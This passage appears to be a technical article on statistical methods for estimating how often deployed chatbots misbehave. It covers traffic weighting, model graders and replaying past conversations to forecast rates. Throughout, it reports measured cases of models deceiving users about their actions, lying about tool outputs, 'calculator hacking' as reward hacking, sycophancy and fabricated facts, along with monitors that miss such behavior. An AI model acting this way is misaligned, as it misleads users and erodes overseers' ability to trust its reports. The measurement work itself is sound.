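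Strata can also omit the feature that triggers a failure. Suppose model A fails on ordinary requests only in long conversations, where its failure rate is 1%. Long conversations make up 10% of ordinary traffic, which gives the same 0.1% failure rate as before, but only 1% of the ordinary test items. An evaluator who stratifies by topic alone will then estimate, on average, a failure rate of 0.01% on ordinary requests, and 0.21% overall instead of 0.30%. The topic shares and the effective sample size would not reveal the mistake.

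Stratifying by length as well removes the hidden bias, but the result then depends on the test's only five long ordinary conversations, which now represent 9.8% of traffic. Each gets a weight of 19.6, and the effective sample size falls from 520 to 286. If the model passes all five, as is likely, the estimate is about 0.2%. If it fails on one, that reply adds almost 2 percentage points.

Capping the weights is the usual compromise. With a cap of 5, one failure among the long conversations would add about 0.5 points, but those conversations would count for only 2.7% of the total instead of 9.8%, so some of the original mismatch would return. Writing additional long test conversations would avoid this tradeoff.

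### When only the overall shares are known

An evaluator often knows the usage shares for separate attributes, such as topic and language, but not for their combinations. *Raking* finds weights that match all the known shares. It scales the weights to match the topic shares, then scales them again to match the language shares. The second step may disturb the topic shares, so both steps are repeated until the weights barely change.

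Suppose 2% of traffic is sensitive, and 90% of traffic is in English and 10% in Hindi. The test has 250 items for each of the four combinations of topic and language. Matching the topics gives weights of 0.04 for sensitive items and 1.96 for the others, as before. Matching the languages then multiplies the Hindi weights by 0.2 and the English weights by 1.8. Because this test is balanced, the topic and language shares both match traffic after one pass, and sensitive requests in Hindi make up 0.2% of the total weight.

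The 0.2% is an estimate that depends on how the test was built. Raking adjusts the totals but preserves the association between topic and language already in the test, which the evaluator set by writing equal numbers of prompts for each combination. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests in either language, 10% of sensitive requests in English and 30% of sensitive requests in Hindi. The raked estimate is 0.34%, but the known totals are consistent with any true rate from 0.30%, if no sensitive requests are in Hindi, to 0.70%, if all of them are. When an evaluator suspects that two features interact, reporting that range is more honest than reporting the raked figure alone.

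Many combinations of features will have only a few test items each. *Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) addresses this by fitting a model that predicts failure from the features, then averaging its predictions over the combinations in proportion to their traffic. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) explains that weights estimate the ratio $D/Q$, while MRP estimates the average outcome for given features. According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), MRP can handle more variables and interactions than standard weighting.

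The multilevel part pulls estimates for small groups toward the average for similar groups. For example, a model might pass all five Hindi medical questions in a test when the average failure rate for similar groups is 2%. If the method gives that average as much weight as 20 items, the estimated failure rate is (0 + 0.02 × 20)/(5 + 20), or 1.6%, rather than 0%. This reduces noise, but it makes an unusually bad group look more ordinary than it is, which is a serious drawback if the purpose is to find such groups.

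MRP still requires knowing how features combine in traffic. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which concerns opinion polls in places without detailed census data, notes that the method needs the full joint distribution of its variables. An evaluator could rake first to estimate the missing combinations, but the result would reflect how features happen to be associated in the test set. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that nobody has shown MRP to be doubly robust, meaning that its estimates remain correct if either the weights or the outcome model is right. If the regression is wrong, the estimate may be wrong even with accurate traffic shares.

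### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

All these methods need a reliable pass or fail for each item, and human grading is expensive. A model can grade thousands of replies cheaply but will make mistakes, some of them systematic. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human grades to correct a large set of model grades. With $y$ for a human grade, $f$ for the grader's verdict, $N$ replies that only the grader has judged, and $n$ that both have judged, the estimate is

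$$\hat{r}_{PP} = \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[y_i - \lambda f(x_i)\right]$$

The first sum runs over the $N$ replies $\tilde{x}_j$, and the second over the $n$ replies $x_i$. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader, and at zero the estimate uses only the human grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the grader is biased, because the human-graded replies show how far off the grader is on average.

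Suppose a grader flags 3.0% of 10,000 replies. The grader and people both check another 500 replies chosen at random, of which the grader flags 16 (3.2%) and the people flag 10 (2.0%). With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 3.0% + (2.0% − 3.2%), or 1.8%.

This helps most when the grader's errors are rare compared with the model's failures. If the 500 checks include seven false alarms and one miss, the standard error is about 0.59 points, barely better than the 0.63 from the human grades alone. With one false alarm and one miss, it would be 0.32. A grader that is wrong on 1% of replies would be excellent for measuring a behavior that occurs in 20% of them but poor for one that occurs in 0.1%.

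The error rate can be much higher for subjective questions. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and it agreed with the human preference 68.34% of the time. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict where the model and people are likely to agree, and uses the model's judgments only for those comparisons. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts replies into groups by the judge's confidence, and one version divides the human grading among the groups in proportion to their size.

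How evaluators choose cases for human grading also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind in AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers. An evaluator who keeps sending graders more cases from whichever topic has looked worst so far needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with traffic weights. Their method calculates the weighted failure or success rate on the reliably labeled items. It then compares the weighted averages of easily collected signals, such as a judge's scores and the model's stated confidence, between those items and the whole test, and adjusts the rate for any difference.

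Zhang and colleagues tested the unweighted version on three models and eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, estimating how accuracy varied with features such as difficulty. With 50 to 200 labels, the mean squared error averaged about 5.5 times lower than with the labels alone. In the same experiments, their adaptation of an existing stratified prediction-powered method did somewhat worse than ignoring the judge. They present the traffic-weighted version only as theory, which assumes that the evaluator knows the ratio $D/Q$ and that this ratio never becomes extremely large.

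## Measuring behavior directly in live traffic

Once a model is in use, an evaluator can avoid weights altogether by drawing a random sample of its replies and grading them. If $k$ of $n$ independently sampled replies show a behavior, the estimated prevalence and its standard error are

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{r}(1 - \hat{r})}{n}}$$

Developers have so many conversations on file that this random error can be tiny. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found that 0.076%, about 1,140, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The standard error is only about 0.002 percentage points. The researchers' choices about grading and counting could easily change the 0.076% figure by more than that.

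### From a sample to a published rate

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. They sampled consumer conversations at random from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential and on four circumstances that could make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. A severe rating for the first kind, reality distortion, means Claude confirmed a user's delusion, for instance about a government plot, or supplied fabricated information.

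The grader's instructions define the behavior being measured, and they don't always work as intended. One scale, written to find people who treat the AI as an authority over them, also flagged people who made the AI call *them* "Master". This was the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations that the researchers broke down by role.

To check Opus's ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Even an error of one level can change the count of severe cases, by moving a conversation across the line between moderate and severe. The researchers also deliberately included many conversations that looked severe. This was sensible because severe cases are so rare, but it makes the check weak evidence about how often Opus flags a harmless conversation.

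Both Anthropic studies in this section used Clio to keep transcripts private, but privacy measures can interfere with grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, and OpenAI suspects that its de-identification software may be causing false positives. For example, if the software removes a name from the user's message, a reply that correctly repeats the name might look fabricated.

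A grader also detects only the behaviors it was built to detect. After a release, Williams and colleagues therefore run an automated audit for new kinds of misbehavior, in addition to rerunning their existing graders on live traffic. One kind that first appeared with GPT-5.1 is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. In live GPT-5.4 traffic, it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies.

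### Production rates in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, estimates how often two of the company's models deceive users. It defines deception as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A monitoring model read the written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. It flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3, the older model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

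On an internal set of labeled conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive replies, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% would be lower in live traffic if deceptive replies are rarer there. The totals also combine minor and serious deception. GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category, leaving out citations that its system prompt required, but in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

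For factual errors, OpenAI ran the models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a grader with web access check the claims in their replies. The absolute rates are in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanies the card:

| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
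| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 main, the faster model | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was 65% lower than o3's by the first measure and 78% lower by the second. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply.

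People agreed with the factuality grader in the GPT-5 system card about 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. Human labels are therefore not always the better standard, especially when checking a claim takes research.

More recent system cards give rates for forbidden content, but these are forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives an estimate of about 47 harassment policy violations per 100,000 outputs (99.9534% compliance). For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated 56 per 100,000. OpenAI made both estimates by having the new model continue its predecessor's conversations. Neither accounts for other safeguards, so OpenAI expects lower rates in the product. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.5 broke the same policy 17.8% of the time, more than 300 times the forecast rate.

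A card published on release day can't contain much live data about the model it describes. The GPT-5.5 card does use production data from GPT-5.4 to check the forecasting method, and OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison shows bias that is sometimes significant.

### Choosing the denominator

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports both a curated test and a traffic estimate. The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Among the older models, o3 averaged 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of production traffic and estimated that fewer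 than 0.01% of all replies showed any sign of political bias.

The test scores measure the degree of bias, so 0.107 doesn't mean that 10.7% of replies were biased. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, scored above zero. The traffic estimate does measure the share of replies that were biased, but as OpenAI points out, it is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. For illustration, if 1% of replies concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political replies were biased. If only 0.1% of replies concerned politics, the same overall rate would mean that 10% of political replies were biased. A reader worried about political bias would want the rate among political replies, which OpenAI did not publish.

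OpenAI also left out the size and dates of the traffic sample. Even if the grader had flagged nothing, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 replies to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took the opposite approach by reporting rates only for the relevant conversations. They studied which values Claude expresses, such as honesty or professionalism, and how it responds to the values that users express. They randomly sampled 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from February 18 to 25, 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model then discarded those in which Claude's replies were mainly factual, which left 308,210, or 44%. Human reviewers checked a sample and found this sorting 94% accurate.

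In the remaining conversations, "helpfulness" was the most common value, at 23.4%, and Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0%. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users were trying to obtain harmful or unethical content. The same count gives a different rate for each possible denominator, as does the count of severe reality distortion potential in the study by Sharma and colleagues:

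| What the researchers counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance to the user's values | All 700,000 sampled conversations | 1.3% |
| | The 308,210 that passed the filter | 3.0% |
| | Those in which Claude had values to respond to | 4.7% |
| Severe reality distortion potential | All 1,499,397 sampled conversations | 0.076% |
| | The 110,233 that passed the screening | 1.0% |

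The 3.0% and 0.076% figures are published, and the others are calculated from them. The two studies' headline rates are not directly comparable because one is a share of selected conversations and the other is a share of all conversations.

Dividing by all conversations assumes that the filter discarded no relevant cases. The 1.3% in the table is therefore probably too low, because Claude may also have resisted some users in conversations that the filter classified as factual.

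Sharma and colleagues measured how much their screener missed by running both it and the full grader on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screener discarded 11.7% of the conversations in which the grader found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion in ordinary traffic, the true rate would be about 0.086% instead of the measured 0.076%. But the screener discarded 78% of the rated conversations and 93% of ordinary ones, so its miss rate may also differ between the two groups.

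The 4.7% depends on how the grader decides that a user has expressed a value. When Huang and colleagues instructed the model to extract only values that users stated explicitly, it found some in 45% of the filtered conversations. Under separate instructions to identify how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found such values in 64%.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the share of Claude conversations that are about coding.

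### What happens outside the conversation

Graders see only the conversation, and much of the harm happens outside it, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had occurred. Users had apparently adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. Some had sent romantic or family messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me".

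Both rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude about it. People with distorted beliefs often don't recognize them, and most of those in the study expressed continued belief rather than regret. The researchers found no cases in which users had demonstrably adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, but a single transcript would rarely reveal that. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not connect advice with its consequences days later.

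Similar text can also be good or bad depending on facts the grader doesn't have. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

User ratings don't solve the problem, because conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in Claude's feedback data.

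### Comparing models that serve different users

About 62% of the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% to Haiku 4.5 and 13% to Opus 4.5, so their 0.076% rate is for the service as a whole. Separate rates for each model wouldn't show which one behaves best, because different people use them for different things. ChatGPT's models also received different questions, because OpenAI's automatic router sent harder ones to GPT-5 Thinking and most others to GPT-5 main, and smaller models took over after a user reached a usage limit.

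If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the usage distributions of models A and B, the difference between their live failure rates is

$$r_B - r_A = \sum_h D_A(h) \left[P(c \mid h, B) - P(c \mid h, A)\right] + \sum_h \left[D_B(h) - D_A(h)\right] P(c \mid h, B)$$

The left-hand sum measures how much more or less often B would fail than A on A's traffic. The right-hand sum measures the difference that comes from the models receiving different requests. Suppose models A and B from the first section's invented comparison each handle half of a service's traffic, but sensitive requests make up 5% of A's share and 1% of B's. Their live failure rates would be 0.595% and 0.535%, so A would look slightly worse. If both received the average mix of 3% sensitive requests, A would fail on 0.397% of replies and B on 0.605%.

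Comparing the same service at different times has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the increase was gradual, and the researchers could not separate the new models' effect from other changes. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users may also have submitted fewer ratings in response to them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

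An *A/B test* deals with this by randomly assigning users to models during the same period. Users can't choose the model whose behavior they prefer, so the two groups differ only by chance in who they are and what they first ask. Their later messages may also differ because they react to different replies, but that is part of the effect of using one model rather than the other.

OpenAI used early A/B tests to compare sycophancy in GPT-5 main and the most recent GPT-4o. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 main for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so the improvement could have been from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 0.1% to 0.03%. On a fixed set of messages likely to elicit sycophancy, GPT-5 main's average sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In this case, the curated test gave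 a fairly good idea of the relative improvement in live use.

Such tests need more replies than they would if the replies were independent, because replies to the same person tend to be alike. With $m$ replies per user and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance is $1 + (m - 1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent replies. If 10,000 users each contribute 100 replies and the correlation is 0.05 (an invented figure), the variance is 5.95 times as large, and the million replies give only as much precision as about 168,000 independent ones.

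All of these measurements are made after real people have received the replies. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a newly deployed version of GPT-4o because of its sycophancy. Releasing a new model to a small group first limits the harm but makes rare problems harder to detect. If calculator hacking occurred at the same rate as in GPT-5.4, a test with 10,000 replies would contain three or four cases on average. A new model that did it twice as often would produce about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

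## Replaying past conversations with a new model

Developers would rather learn a model's failure rates before release, while they can still retrain the model or hold it back. *Deployment simulation* tries to estimate these rates using real conversations that people had with the model's predecessor. The unreleased model, called the *candidate model*, writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader checks that reply for misconduct. Williams and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes in behavior, but one was off by a factor of 21. In a preregistered comparison, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

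### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the deployed model Y and the candidate X. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages from Y's recent traffic, each with the same chance of selection. Keep the conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard everything after it.
2. Have X write the next reply to each of these prefixes, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
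3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write a grader for each, and freeze the graders' instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, run the same graders on X's own traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write the forecast for behavior $c$ as $r_c(X \to Y)$ and the rate after release as $r_c(X)$. The arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the model whose traffic supplied the prefix, so GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations is 5.4 → 5.2. In the notation of the first section,

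$$r_c(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h) \times P_{\text{sim}}(c \mid h, X)$$

$$r_c(X) = \sum_h D_X(h) \times P_{\text{live}}(c \mid h, X)$$

Here $D_Y$ and $D_X$ are the usage distributions of models Y and X. $P_{\text{sim}}$ is the chance that X shows the behavior in the replay, and $P_{\text{live}}$ is the chance that it does in the product. The forecast is right if people have the same mix of conversations with X as they had with Y, and X behaves the same way in the replay as in the product.

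A replay can produce a failure even if the original conversation had none, because the new model writes a fresh reply. Tracking another behavior requires only another grader, whereas a curated test would need a new set of prompts.

X writes only one reply per prefix. If the sampled message is the tenth in a conversation, X sees nine earlier replies that Y wrote, and the replay doesn't show how the user would have reacted to X. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates. This is mildly reassuring for the behaviors they track, which a grader can spot in a single reply, but less so for habits that take a long conversation to develop.

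### The releases and the rival forecasts

The study uses about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 each from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with the exclusions described earlier. OpenAI released no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The four deployments allow three forecasts, since each model after GPT-5 can continue its predecessor's conversations. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast before seeing any of the outcomes and the other two retrospectively.

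The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven are kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and encouragement of delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as telling the user that work is continuing in the background when it isn't. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the live replies. Grading both the same way makes the comparison fair, but a grader that mistook fiction for harassment would do so in both sets, and the forecast would still look accurate.

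Williams and colleagues compared their forecast with two alternatives that take less work, since it is only useful if it beats them. The simpler one assumes that each behavior will be exactly as common as it was under the previous model. The other, the conversion described earlier, estimates live rates from GPT-5.4's scores on Challenging Prompts, using a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the earlier models' rates. This is possible for only nine kinds of content, because Challenging Prompts doesn't cover the rest.

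Such a line can go badly wrong when a model passes the whole test. GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 failed on none. The fitted line turned that into a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 11.4. (To keep the logarithms finite, the researchers add half a failure to every count and one reply to every total.)

### Did the rate go up or down?

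For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. With nine kinds of content and three releases, there are 27 cases in which both the simulation and Challenging Prompts could supply an answer:

| Change in the live rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |
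| **All** | **27** | **20** | **16** |

The advantage comes entirely from the larger changes. For the smaller ones, both methods predicted the direction of change barely better than chance. This is not a serious failing, because some of those changes were tiny. For example, unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Thirteen cases is also a small sample. The two methods disagreed in only five of them, and the simulation was correct in all five. Three of the five concern extremist content, for which no model failed any of the test prompts, so Challenging Prompts gave a tie each time and the researchers counted it as wrong. A set of prompts that every model passes can't show a change, which is a real weakness of the test, but much of the gap between 12 and 7 correct forecasts therefore comes from one category. The simulation's only error among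 the larger changes was to forecast a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, when the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

When the researchers included the behaviors that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation got the direction of the larger changes right 84% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omits the restriction to larger changes and gives the 92% figure as the share of error trends that the simulation predicted correctly. Over all 27 cases, the share was 74%.

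The restriction also matters because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by 1.5×. The 92% measures how reliably the forecast shows large changes that do occur, but a developer looking at a forecast needs to know whether to believe a large change it shows. The published rates for GPT-5.4 allow a rough estimate. For eight of the 20 behaviors, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by at least 1.5×. Five of those rates then moved in the forecast direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking (passing off browser arithmetic as a search), were forecast to fall but became more common.

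That count makes the method look slightly worse than it should, because the researchers' own direction test compares two simulated rates, one for each model. An error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. Still, eight is a small sample, and all three mistakes would falsely reassure a developer.

### How close the forecasts came

Forecasting an actual rate is harder than forecasting a direction. The results for three behaviors show how much the accuracy varied (cases per 100,000 replies):

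| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. Its rate tripled with the new model, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer who had seen that prediction before release would have had good reason to investigate. For fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the simulation. Assuming no change would also have been more accurate for calculator hacking, because the rate rose and the simulation predicted a fall.

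Williams and colleagues summarize such errors by dividing the larger of the forecast and the live rate by the smaller. This *multiplicative error* treats forecasts of half and double the live rate as equally wrong. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across the three releases, and a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and live rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 behavior-release pairs.

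A correlation of 0.91 sounds impressive, but some of these behaviors are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the live rates ran from about 2 per 100,000 for openly reasoning that it was in a test to 322 for fabricated facts. Any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome, including the assumption of no change. The comparison for GPT-5.4, calculated here from the published rates for all 20 behaviors, is much closer than the headline figure suggests:

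| | Simulation | No change from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Behaviors forecast within 2× | 15 | 13 |
| Largest error | 21× | about 5× |
| Correlation of log rates | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The two forecasts fail on different behaviors, however. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the eleven live rates that changed by at least 1.5× from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The first result is partly due to how the cases were selected, because the no-change forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5× whenever a rate changes by that much.

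Even so, the simulation can predict changes in behavior, which the no-change forecast never can. A developer might reasonably accept more error on stable behaviors to learn in advance that lying about tools is about to triple. But the simulation also produces false signals, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

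### The registered tests

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, to guard against choosing a flattering measure afterward. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change. They also hypothesized that it would beat the forecasts from Challenging Prompts.

The registered score is the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is true. For a forecast $p$ and a live share $q$, the score per reply is

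$$L(p) = -\left[q \log p + (1 - q) \log(1 - p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is $p = q$. For rare behaviors, the penalty for being off by a given factor is roughly proportional to how common the behavior is. The penalty for underestimating by half is 50 times as large for a behavior that occurs 200 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs four times. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that large multiplicative errors matter more than absolute ones. They chose the score for statistical convenience, because it follows directly from how they sampled the replies.

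For each behavior, the researchers subtracted the no-change forecast's score from the simulation's, then averaged the 20 differences. They used a *sign-flip test* to judge whether the average could be luck. If neither forecast is better, each difference is equally likely to favor either one, so they computed the average under every possible combination of signs, about a million in all. The *p-value* is the share of combinations whose average is at least as favorable to the simulation as the actual one. It was 0.66, which does not support the main hypothesis.

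Three common behaviors decided the result. Summed over all behaviors, the simulation's score was worse by about 65, in units of 0.00001. Fabricated facts added 100 to that total and calculator hacking added 57, while lying about tools reduced it by 97. The other 17 behaviors nearly cancelled out. If the replay had reproduced calculator hacking correctly, the total would have been close to zero, which would still not have been a clear win for the simulation.

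Against Challenging Prompts, the simulation had the better score for six of the nine kinds of content, and the p-value was 0.047. Results below 0.05 conventionally count as significant, but Williams and colleagues say that this one shouldn't count as confirmation, because of how the analysis changed along the way:

| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
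|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6, 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered April 20, after changes to the replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers registered their original forecasts on March 6. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, although OpenAI's safety report for the model is dated March 5. Either way, the forecasts preceded the traffic used to check them, which runs from March 12 to 26. After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, keeping the same behaviors, hypotheses and scoring. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

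The researchers then found two mistakes: a programming error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look far worse than it was. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better, but the researchers corrected them and published all three sets of results, which makes the study more credible. The evidence is still weaker than the word "preregistered" suggests, because the forecasts that count date from six weeks after the release. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, while the paper uses the more exact term "outcome-blinded".

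OpenAI did publish some forecasts at release, in the GPT-5.4 system card, for the 11 kinds of forbidden or harmful content. Their median error against the live rates in the later paper was 1.9×, compared with 1.6× for the April forecasts and 1.5× for assuming no change. Ten of the 11 were too low. Part of the gap may come from changes in sampling or grading, because the two documents also give different rates for GPT-5.2. The system card puts its rate of forbidden sexual content at 59 per 100,000, and the paper puts it at 89.

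### Finding failures that nobody was looking for

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misconduct that the audit could have found in ChatGPT during the period they studied. It is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 and which they class as reward hacking. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it as using the calculator to avoid citations.

The researchers ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 continuing GPT-5's conversations and found the behavior. If OpenAI had run this audit before releasing GPT-5.1, it would have had a chance to fix the problem or at least watch for it. GPT-5 didn't show the behavior, so it wouldn't have appeared in any record of GPT-5's conversations, and an evaluator would have had to think of it before writing a test for it.

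But this was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. Success here doesn't establish that the audit would find a behavior a hundred times rarer, or one that is harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence for the same reason.

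For GPT-5.4, they registered a third hypothesis, that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. That threshold comes from the sample size of 700,000 replies. A behavior at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten unknown kinds at that rate, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

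The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the audit always notices a behavior that appears ten times or more. One retrospective success with a common behavior is weak evidence for that assumption. The audit could miss a subtle form of manipulation that appears 200 times in the sample if the auditing model considered each instance acceptable.

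### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can fail because the conversations changed or because the replay was unrealistic. After releasing GPT-5.4, the researchers could separate the two by having the model continue its own conversations, which gives a rate written as 5.4 → 5.4. The ratio of forecast to live rate then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

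The left-hand factor is the *environment error*. It compares GPT-5.4 in the replay with GPT-5.4 in the product on the same mix of conversations, so it isolates errors caused by the replay environment. The right-hand factor is the *prefix error*. Its numerator and denominator use the same replay and differ only in the source of the conversations. The prefix error includes changes in what people ask and the effect of continuing from GPT-5.2's earlier replies instead of GPT-5.4's own.

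Errors from the replay and from the old conversations can cancel out. If the replay halves a behavior's estimated rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that either error is small.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment, although Williams and colleagues had reason to expect the conversations to be the main problem, since users change what they ask and a new model meets replies it didn't write. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic replay, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. The calculator-hacking error was 21×, so if the conversations account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must have made the behavior at least eight times too rare in the replay.

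Chance can't explain much of that gap, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the live rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

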